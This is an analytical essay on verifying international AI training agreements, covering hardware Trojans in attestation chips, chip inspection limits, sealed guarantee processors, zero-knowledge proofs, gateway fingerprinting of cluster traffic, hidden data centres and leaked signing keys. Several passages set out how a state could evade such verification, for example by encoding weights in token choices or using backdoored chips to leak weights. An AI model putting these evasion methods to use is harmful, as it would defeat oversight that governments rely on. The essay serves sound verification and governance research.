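| Who has power over the chipmaker | What the verifying state may fear | What the training state may fear |
|---|---|---|
| The training state | The chips will sign anything | Little |
| The verifying state | The training state has extracted keys from the chips | The chips leak weights or stop working on command |
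| A third state | The training state has extracted keys or put pressure on the chipmaker | The verifying state has put pressure on the chipmaker |

### China's own accelerators

China already fits the table's first row. Huawei makes Ascend accelerators (chips specialised for AI, like NVIDIA's GPUs). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that the company's head, Eric Xu, says they now outsell NVIDIA's chips in China, though Huawei concedes that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market is hard to measure.

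Huawei expects to release the training version of its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. It says that each chip will be roughly twice as good as its predecessor, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026), which also reported the new date. Huawei's chips still trail NVIDIA's best, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. The company is trying to make up for this by connecting more of them (*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, Cooter, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei plans an architecture with a million processors but admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

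Opinions on how far China has caught up differ partly because they concern different things. Ansari cites one assessment that puts China generations behind in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and another that finds Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. For a verifier, it matters more that the chips exist and that the Chinese government has power over their maker. Washington could trust an attestation from a Chinese laboratory's Ascend chips about as much as a signed letter from Beijing, and Beijing would have equally little reason to trust one from NVIDIA chips in an American data centre. Other countries may face the same problem, since The Straits Times mentions Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei is exploring.

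Domestic production also weakens plans to build verification features into all advanced chips, because foreign governments can't force a state that makes its own chips to include them. Ansari points out that such plans depend on a small number of manufacturers, and that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. Developing the features would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take another four.

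### Changes during design and fabrication

A hidden malicious circuit is called a hardware Trojan. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, whereas attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour are more common once the chip is in use.

A Trojan in an attestation chip could be very simple. Suppose it waits for one particular 128-bit pattern and then signs whatever data comes next. The chip would behave normally in every test that didn't include the pattern. A tester who tried a billion patterns a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

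In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) developed a threat model covering design through manufacturing and identified the attacks with the greatest impact. They found that no existing countermeasure gives enough protection on its own. Design review, for example, can't detect what the factory adds later. Inspection under a microscope can reveal such additions, but a chip that matches a malicious design will pass. Ordinary tests miss a Trojan that activates only on a rare signal.

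They recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips and production steps where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral third parties could do the checks, and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data could help chipmakers provide evidence without revealing trade secrets. They hope this would let even rival states cooperate. For training claims, the circuits that hold attestation keys would be obvious candidates for the strictest checks.

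Inspectors could also visit the factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspections to confirm that a plant makes only authorised designs and that new chips contain the agreed verification features. The state that owns the plant would have to let inspectors see some of its most valuable industrial secrets.

Designers can try to leave an attacker less room, but this has limits too. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened chip layouts for the 7-nanometre generation while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

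### How well inspectors can find altered circuits

Most methods for finding Trojans require the design files or a chip that is known to be clean. *COVERT* (2026) notes that these methods don't work for finished commercial chips, because buyers have neither.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors who have a chip's design files can detect alterations. They used chips from four generations, which are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team secretly changed ten cells in each design file instead. A cell is a small group of transistors that performs a basic logical operation. Another team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to look for differences between the chip and the file.

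| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three misses were cells that the team had replaced with others. Cells added in places that should have been empty were easier to find. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It suggests that a clean room and a specialised microscope would improve the results.

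Dirt and blurry images make changes hard to detect, and some cells with different functions also look identical from the back. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* after studying the same images. In many of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. They found five indistinguishable pairs in the 28-nanometre generation, one each at 40 and 90 nanometres, and none at 65. Their improved software found every change in the original test, including the three missed earlier, but usually failed to detect simulated swaps within the most similar pairs.

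Dorschel and colleagues made such a swap in a simulated 28-nanometre processor. Replacing just two cells made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, which an attacker could use to get around secure boot or read secret keys. An honest designer can prevent these particular swaps with little overhead by not using cells that have a lookalike.

This defence assumes that the designer is honest and that the attacker can only swap standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues write that no defence is practical against an essentially unrestricted attacker. For example, a factory could change the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties without changing the visible shapes. A state that controls both the designer and the factory is close to unrestricted.

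AI chips are also much larger and newer than the ones in the test. The photographed areas measured one to two square millimetres, while an H100 measures about 800 and is made with a 4-nanometre process. At the pace of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a whole H100, and its finer details would require sharper images. Inspectors would probably have to concentrate on the circuits that hold and use the keys.

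This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. If a state alters a whole production run, inspectors need to examine only one chip, provided they recognise the change. But if the state makes a second set of masks and mixes 40 altered chips into a batch of 40,000, inspectors who pick 100 chips at random have only about a 10% chance of including an altered one.

### Whether tamper evidence is enough

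Ansari thinks tamper-evident chips are enough against states, as in nuclear safeguards, because inspectors can later find traces of an attack. For example, they can cut a chip open or compare a data centre's chips with a registry. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also think tamper-evident hardware is enough for checking past training, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. They suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide.

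Server seals that inspectors check are a good defense against attacks like TEE.fail, whose equipment leaves no marks on the processor but must be installed inside the server. A state has good reason not to try such an attack if it would lose a valuable agreement when inspectors found a broken seal.

Seals are less useful against a chip that was malicious when it left the factory, because nobody needs to open it again to tamper with it. The comparison with nuclear material also fails here, because inspectors can measure uranium with their own instruments, whereas an attestation is a measurement made by the device they are checking. Both states have to agree that a chip is sound before they seal it.

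Some researchers doubt that rival states can obtain AI chips that they both trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a verification system that rival states could use without such chips. The case for this approach is that every chipmaker is under some government's power, and that inspectors cannot examine every chip or recognise every change.

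The disagreement is mostly about manufacturing. Ansari also thinks the most serious threat from states is that they could compromise chips during production. If both sides could watch a trusted chip being designed and made, tamper evidence could protect it afterwards. Neither side is likely to get such access to the other's most advanced accelerators, but they might get it for a much smaller chip.

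### Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a proposal for such a chip. A guarantee processor beside each accelerator would monitor its work, and a secure enclosure would protect both from physical tampering. The guarantee processor could then sign a statement certifying that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the data or the weights. The guarantee processor can be small and simple, so its designers could publish its whole design without revealing how the accelerator works.

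Petrie and Aarne favour a version that doesn't require trust in the accelerator. The guarantee processor would sit in the path of all data entering and leaving the accelerator, perhaps inside the network controller that connects it to other servers. The guarantee processor could repeat a small part of the accelerator's work to check that its reports were true. Checking one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, for example, would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. This design could in principle be used with an Ascend accelerator that the verifying state doesn't trust.

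Both states would still have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking it by comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Their regular structure is easier to inspect, and engineers can arrange the same logic in different ways, so a factory can't easily predict where to put a Trojan. A device could also contain processors from three manufacturers and use the result that most of them agree on.

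Aarne and Petrie adapt this last idea to two hostile blocs. Each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor, and the device locks if the two processors' outputs differ. The processors sit inside two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc. Each bloc then needs to trust only its own parts, and other countries can trust the device if they believe the blocs won't collude. The duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

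A false certificate would now require both processors to fail. Either bloc could still disrupt the other's work by making its own processor disagree, and a processor that sees the weights might also leak them. Each bloc could instead make all the protection for the other's chips. This would suit the enclosures better than the processors, for which Aarne and Petrie reject it because one bloc could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other's chips.

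Petrie and Aarne are also uncertain how well the physical protection would work. They count four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but it is unclear whether they would withstand state-backed attackers. AI accelerators also give off much more heat than these devices, and an enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Mathematical methods can help establish that a processor's logic is correct, but they are much less useful for verifying a physical barrier.

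Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier training. If a manufacturer started now, the replacement would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding guarantee processors to existing accelerators would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such version in under two years. But an added processor is easier to disconnect, and a state could divert some accelerators to a secret data centre before anyone fitted them with one.

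### Proving training on a rival's chips

The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who made the prover's chips. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model and computes the proof on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the US government can check the proof on its own computers and rely on the result, even if Huawei built the chips to deceive.

A proof would not stop the chips from leaking the laboratory's secrets. Suppose the laboratory used NVIDIA GPUs instead, and American agencies had secretly put a backdoor in them. The GPUs have to read the weights to train the model and compute the proof, so they could hide copies of the weights in ordinary network traffic. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which a hidden channel of one megabit per second would carry out in less than three weeks. The rival would then have the weights, even though the proof was still sound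 and revealed nothing about them.

A backdoored chip could also make the proof leak secrets. Proofs and commitments hide the witness with random numbers, and a chip could generate numbers that its maker can predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, one of the two standards under suspicion, generated random numbers that anyone who knew a secret relation between its constants could predict. A rival who knew the numbers used in a proof could test guesses about the training data and extract information about the weights. The laboratory can protect itself by combining random numbers from several independent sources, because the result is unpredictable if at least one source is.

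Preventing theft through the network is harder. The laboratory could disconnect the cluster from the outside world and let out only the finished proof, but it would then need a safe way to release the model. Alternatively, it could place a small trusted chip at the exit that lets through only results with a proof of correctness. That would leave a malicious GPU little room to hide anything in a result, but the GPU would have to prove all its work.

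Using domestic chips removes the rival's backdoor but makes the proof slower. At the thousandfold overhead estimated earlier, proving the example training run would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost two years. A state with fewer, slower accelerators would need longer.

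## Checking a treaty without a chip both sides trust

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter agreement led by the same two countries. It would cap training at 10^24 operations and restrict some research, to prevent anyone from building AI far beyond human ability before the risks are under control.

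A limit on operations is only a stand-in for safety. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They work with computation limits because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss how to verify such a case.

Under the imagined treaty, the state laboratory declares its training run of 6 × 10^24 operations to the rival government. Each state is the prover for its own laboratories and the verifier for the other's. Neither state trusts the other's chips or will show the other its weights.

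### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* starts from declarations. Each state reports its large clusters and what it used them for, and the verifier then has four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the verifier must confirm | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared work happened as declared | Report 6 × 10^24 operations for a run that used 2 × 10^25 |
| 1B | Declared work obeys the rules | Declare two permitted runs, although the second continues training the first model past the limit |
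| 2A | Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | Train a second model on chips reported as idle |
| 2B | No large clusters are missing from the declarations | Train in a building the verifier doesn't know about |

A state that wants to cheat will violate the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught. If the verifier would catch 99% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden clusters, its overall chance of catching a cheating state is about 20%. A state could also split a forbidden run between a declared cluster and a hidden one, so that each part looks too small to matter. The verifier can allow for this by setting a lower threshold for each subgoal than for the treaty as a whole.

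The framework is meant for runs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for three months could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the imagined limit is near the bottom of the range the framework is meant to cover. Checking much smaller runs would require more precise tools and intrude more on ordinary computing.

### Why evidence about one run is not enough

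A valid attestation or zero-knowledge proof could satisfy subgoals 1A and 1B for the declared run, though the attestation would do so only if the rival trusted the chips. Neither would satisfy 2A or 2B.

Suppose the laboratory has 2,000 H100s that average 40% of their top speed. The declared run takes 87 days. In the other 278 days of the year, the same chips could perform 1.9 × 10^25 operations, almost twice the limit. The evidence about the declared run would be the same whether the chips spent those days idle or training a forbidden model. Proving more runs doesn't solve the problem, because the laboratory chooses which runs to prove. Shavit also notes that disclosing runs does not prove that there were no undisclosed ones.

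*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, lists the greater difficulty of proving negative claims as one of the main challenges. One leaked training log can prove a violation, but a state has to account for all its chips to show its innocence.

Attestations could support a completeness claim about known clusters if chips could not run without producing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a design in which permanent secure boot forces each chip to sign a certificate for every job, and the owner can't discard any. The full set of certificates would satisfy 2A. But the rival would have to trust the chips' designers and factories, and the states might have to replace millions of insecure chips. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The certificates would also not reveal a hidden cluster of older chips.

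### A neutral cluster for replay

Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs and instead proposed using a neutral cluster that both states trust, with no connection to outside networks. The laboratory would bring its training transcript to the cluster, which would rerun parts of the training and compare the results with weight hashes that inspectors had collected from a random sample of chips.

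Such a cluster can be small. Replaying 1% of the declared run would take 100 H100s about 17 days at 40% of their top speed. Two governments can guard 100 chips in one room much more easily than they can agree on the design of every chip in both countries.

The two sides also don't need to trust the same things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier supply, secure and operate the computers, so that it can believe the results. The prover controls the room around them, so that its secrets can't leave. It can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, search the staff for storage devices and watch what appears on the screens. The prover also limits the output. If each test reports only "pass" or "fail", a thousand tests can reveal at most a thousand bits, while a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each contains 1.6 trillion bits.

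Replay is harder on chips that differ from those used in training. If the laboratory trained on Huawei's Ascend accelerators and the neutral cluster uses NVIDIA GPUs, rounding differences may prevent an honest replay from matching. The laboratory could convert its code for the verifier's chips, but the verifier would then have to accept approximate results. Another option is to simulate an Ascend chip in software, but a hardware expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead of simulating AI chips at around 10,000-fold. A third option is to put a few Ascend chips inside the guarded cluster and compare their results with those of other chips. Repeatable software such as OPEN-1B's would remove the mismatch, but the treaty would have to require it before training began.

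Replay on a neutral cluster helps mainly with 1A and 1B. Shavit's hashes could also expose undeclared work, because a sampled chip might hold a hash that belongs to no declared run. This works only if the chip's firmware records its work accurately, and a state that makes its own chips could design them to omit the secret run.

### Recording everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording the data on a data centre's outside connections instead. A secretly trained model is of limited use if it can't leave the building. The verifier therefore keeps a hash of everything that passes in or out, and the prover must be able to explain any of it later:

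1. Guards and cameras ensure that all data entering or leaving passes through a gateway device.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet (a small unit of network data) that a sender could use for hidden messages, such as the number at which a connection starts counting. It fills them with random numbers that neither state controls.
3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message.
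4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
5. An optical splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal. The prover computes the hashes itself and confirms that the verifier receives nothing else.
6. The prover stores the original data. When the verifier later challenges a hash, the prover sends the matching data to a guarded facility, which replays the computation without showing the data to the verifier.

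The random numbers come from a digital coin flip. Each state commits to a string of bits, then both reveal their strings. The gateway writes 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither state can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's string.

The splitter contains no processor. It divides a beam of light, and another passive component stops the prover from sending anything back up the fibre to disturb the verifier's copy. The prover also controls a device that fixes the timing of the hashes, to keep the verifier's processor from leaking secrets by varying the pauses. The verifier watches that device through another splitter. Only one state therefore has to trust each processor, and the other can check its output. This avoids the problem of altered chips, since the two states never have to agree that any particular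 chip is sound.

### How many records to challenge

The verifier can't replay everything, so it challenges records at random. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 challenges, the chance of detection is

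1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96%.

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges work equally well for a million records or a trillion. It holds only if a false record always fails the check.

The result also depends heavily on f, which can be tiny if a state has to smuggle out only one model. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second for customers. Each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging, so the data centre sends out around 80 gigabytes a second. At 200 gigabytes, the running example's model would take up 2.5 seconds of this traffic. If the state sends the model out within one day, the false share of that day's records is

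2.5 / 86,400 ≈ 0.003%.

The verifier would then have only a 9% chance of catching it with 3,200 challenges, and would need about 100,000 for a 95% chance. It could ask for that many, but the guarded facility would have to check them all. A data centre used only for training is easier to watch, because it has little need to send out 200 gigabytes except when it releases a finished model.

### Hiding a model in ordinary answers

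A state could also hide the model in answers that pass the check. If replay tolerates small rounding differences, the prover can sometimes choose between two acceptable tokens and use that choice to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For the 200,000 GPUs, that comes to 40 million bits a second, enough to send out the 200-gigabyte model in 11 hours. This is the worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the cheating prover controls every answer.

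Exact replay would close this channel, because only one token would then be correct. The prover would have to record its software versions, random seeds and which requests it processed together, and the verifier would need identical chips or an exact simulation of them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem for their design.

Other channels are much smaller. A prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points at which answers break off. A data centre of this size should have about 96 real failures a day, and each faked one could encode up to 13 bits. At 96 faked failures a day, smuggling out the 200-gigabyte model would take more than three million years.

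But a state could train a forbidden model, use it inside the data centre and send out only its most valuable conclusions, which might fit in a few thousand bits. The gateway makes it hard to remove the results of secret work, but does not prevent the work. The design also relies on guards to stop people from carrying disks out, and on other measures against signals sent by radio or through the power lines.

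Nobody has yet tested the whole device. A software simulation of the packet-cleaning stage handled 39 million bits a second, while a single link at a data centre's edge often carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built packet-cleaning hardware that works at the higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

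### Accounting for the chips' time

To catch the secret work itself, the verifier has to account for how the chips' time was used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests attaching sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. In the earlier example, the laboratory's 2,000 H100s needed 87 days for the declared run. If the sensors show that the chips were heavily used all year, the laboratory has to declare what they did in the other 278 days, and the verifier can replay part of that work.

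The laboratory might claim that the declared run took all year because its software was slow. The verifier would then have to estimate how fast the run should have been, which requires a good model of the rival's chips and software. Small errors in such estimates matter in large clusters. If the verifier can account for the use of 100,000 H100s only to within 10%, the work of 10,000 chips could go undetected. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would reach the treaty limit in 29 days.

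Network taps inside the cluster could give a more exact account, because servers that train a model together exchange data constantly. Recording all the traffic between individual chips would require changes to advanced networking hardware, some of which is built into the same package as the chip. Taps between servers are simpler but record less.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes combining cryptographic proofs with taps that hash the traffic between servers. The laboratory commits to its dataset, starting weights and model architecture before training, and to intermediate results during it. The verifier then picks training steps at random, and the laboratory proves in zero knowledge that the declared calculation produced both the committed results and the recorded traffic. Without the taps, the laboratory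 could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

The laboratory doesn't have to take its weights or data to a neutral cluster, and the proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, excluding the proofs, the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because the software has to produce repeatable results. These figures are targets for a system that nobody has built, and the proposal lists thirteen open problems. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

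If the taps recorded all traffic between servers, a second run on the same cluster would leave data that no declared job explained. The taps can't see traffic inside a server, but a single server with eight H100s would need about a century to reach 10^25 operations. The scheme could therefore help with 2A as well as 1A, but only in data centres where the state has let inspectors install taps.

### Finding hidden data centres

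In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored ones, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computation.

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise by their size and cooling equipment. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones. The table shows how hidden sites look from outside and how soon they could break the treaty, assuming their chips average 40% of their top speed.

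| Hidden H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled equipment, unusual for a building this size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Under 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | About 8 years |

A site that looks like a supermarket from above could therefore break the imagined treaty in less than a year. Breaking the stricter limit of 10^24 operations would take the site 29 days and a container less than ten months. Better training methods will make this problem worse, because negotiators will have to keep lowering the limit to cover models with the same abilities.

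Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres. A 10-megawatt data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants. A 0.1-megawatt data centre is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The state may also control the utility that keeps the records.

These estimates assume that the state isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried could hide a cluster of 10,000 H100s or, with difficulty, even 100,000. A state could also spread its chips over many small sites that train together over the internet, as the participants in Covenant-72B did.

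Another approach is to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner. Further research could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a violation would require far fewer chips.

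New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site and check a random sample later. Suppose a register lists a million chips and a state has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors who ask to see 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing, provided the state can't fake the chips' identities. Sampling can't catch chips that never entered the register, so the United States and China would both have to admit inspectors to their factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

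People may be the best source of information about a hidden site. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which doesn't need the other state's permission. But a state can restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and as AI systems take over more of the engineering, the project will need fewer people who might talk.

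### Whether the tools will be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that verification may be workable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a similar conclusion for the long run. It offers a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies, but predicts that states will be able to get around the chip-based and external verification devices until researchers make substantial progress.

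Ansari is more worried about time. Of the 20 mechanisms in that survey, the ones a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant operation counters, proofs of training and guarantee processors, still need basic development. Physical inspection is the main exception. The critical mechanisms could take six to eight years or more. Governments could require them while chip manufacturing is concentrated, but that concentration may last only until some point between 2032 and 2036.

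Ansari's timetable applies mostly to declared chips, and the external tools could shorten it. The gateway uses parts that engineers can already buy, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype of their scheme in about three years. Koopmanschap and Barten's objection is therefore more serious for a treaty with a limit of 10^25 operations. Better evidence about declared data centres can't compensate for a poor chance of finding undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't recommend putting most research into detection, because progress there may be harder.

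If the two states can't agree on how to monitor a declared cluster, inspectors can fall back on confirming that its power is off. This is much simpler than verifying a training run, but the state loses the use of its chips.

### Official talks and early trials

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a new dialogue on AI safety was among the most important results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. China announced it as a formal outcome, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society wrote. Asia Society warns that disputes over access, verification and relative advantage could easily disrupt the talks.

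In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three approaches that the two countries could combine: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections fit most naturally under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues stress that the methods differ in maturity. Researchers will have to test possible arrangements, and work with the authorities and companies involved, to find ones that both countries can accept.

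Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo has a stake in this because it is an engineering firm that builds such tools. It is working on a pilot that combines network taps with replay on one rack of NVIDIA H200s.

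Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a tougher trial on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods, decides for itself what to test and publishes the results, including the failures.

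## Training claims re-examined after keys leak or assumptions fail

Suppose that in September 2026 a company fine-tunes an open model with 13 billion weights on 300 passages from novels it has licensed. It sends a regulator an attestation from a rented server, with hashes of the dataset and the finished weights. It also sends a step-by-step zero-knowledge proof that links commitments to the same data and weights.

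In 2029, either an attestation key leaks or someone disproves a mathematical assumption behind the proof. In 2032, a publisher sues the company for training on pirated novels, and a court has to decide how far it can still trust the evidence from 2026.

### Backdated attestations

Whoever holds an attestation key can sign any statement with it, as Chuang and colleagues did with the Intel key they extracted in 2025. The holder can also put any date on the statement, because a signature is computed from the secret key and the statement's text and does not depend on when it is made. A thief who obtains the key in 2029 can therefore sign a backdated statement about a training run in September 2026.

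The leak weakens the company's attestation as evidence, even though the attestation is genuine. Suppose the court starts with even odds that the company is honest. If a dishonest company had a 1% chance of producing a valid attestation before the leak, the attestation would have raised those odds to 100 to 1. But if a dishonest company could easily have bought the leaked key, it would almost certainly have a valid attestation too, so the odds stay about even.

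A leaked key can also protect a guilty company. If the genuine record from 2026 lists a pirated novel, the company can claim that a rival used the key to forge the record.

The regulator's random number does not solve the problem, because by 2029 a forger can copy it from the files into a new statement.

The court needs evidence that the attestation existed before the leak. The company can provide it by sending a hash of the attestation to an independent append-only log on the day of the run. A forger in 2029 cannot add an entry to the 2026 part of the log if several organisations have kept copies of the log's hashes from 2026. The random number gives the earliest date the chip could have signed the attestation, and the log entry gives the latest.

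The log must also stay reliable over time. If its operator's signature is the only evidence for the dates, a forger with the operator's leaked key could backdate log entries too. The operator should also rehash the old entries with a stronger function and publish the result before anyone breaks the original one.

A timestamp helps only if the key was still secret on that date, and investigators may not know when it leaked. A key that turns up for sale in 2029 could have been stolen in 2025. The standard format for revocation lists has an optional field for the date of a suspected leak, but the manufacturer has to work out that date from the remaining evidence. If the company had owned the server, it could have extracted the key before the run, and a timestamp from the day of the run would prove very little.

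### One chip's key and the manufacturer's root key

The damage depends on which key leaks. A forger with one chip's key can sign only as that chip, so a run on 40 servers would still have 39 sound attestations, provided the regulator had registered a separate key for each server. A forger with the manufacturer's root key can issue certificates dated 2026 for chips that never existed and sign anything as those chips.

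| What fails in 2029 | What a forger can do | What the manufacturer can repair | What the court needs in order to trust an attestation from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | Sign in that chip's name | Revoke one certificate | A timestamp from before the leak |
| The root key | Invent chips and sign in their names | Issue a new root and certify the real chips again | A list of real chips from before the leak |
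| The signature scheme | Sign in the name of any chip or manufacturer that uses it | Very little without new keys and often new chips | A timestamp from before the failure, in a log that does not depend on the scheme |

Verifiers who check the revocation list stop accepting a revoked certificate, which protects them from later forgeries. Revocation does not make old attestations credible again. A verifier that rejects everything signed under the revoked certificate will reject the company's genuine attestation along with the false ones. To keep the genuine one, the court would have to accept attestations with a timestamp from before the leak and reject the rest.

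A root key is harder to revoke because no higher key certifies it. Verifiers keep their own copies of the root certificate, so the manufacturer must get each verifier to replace its copy. The chips may be unharmed. Each still holds its own secret key, and the manufacturer can certify those keys under a new root if it kept a reliable list of them from the factory.

If the manufacturer published that list before the leak, the court can also use it to confirm that the company's server contained a real chip. The thief who stole the root key never had that chip's own key, so the court can trust the attestation without relying on the root key's signature.

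Some systems give the same secret to many machines, so the failure of one chip affects all of them. Secret, a blockchain network that promises confidential computing, shares a master key among all its validators (the machines that run it). Chuang and colleagues extracted the master key from a single machine. After such a leak, a network can adopt a new key for new data, but it cannot protect old encrypted data that an attacker has already copied.

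### What a broken assumption does to a proof

Cryptographic proofs do not rely on a manufacturer's key that a forger could steal, but they can rely on mathematical assumptions that later fail. The commitments in zkDL, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT, for example, depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve it in 2029, these systems would no longer be sound, and a forger could produce convincing proofs of false claims. Their old proofs might still keep the information behind them secret.

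Anyone who can solve the math problem that the proof system relies on can now produce a valid-looking proof of a false statement. A proof from 2026 keeps most of its value as evidence if the company had it timestamped then, because as far as anyone knows, nobody could have forged it at the time. Without a timestamp, a court cannot rule out that the company made the proof after forgery became possible.

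The commitment to the data is a bigger worry. The court wants to know whether the committed dataset contains the publisher's novels, and the company can now open the old commitment to a different dataset without them. A genuine proof from 2026 does not prevent this, since it refers only to the commitment.

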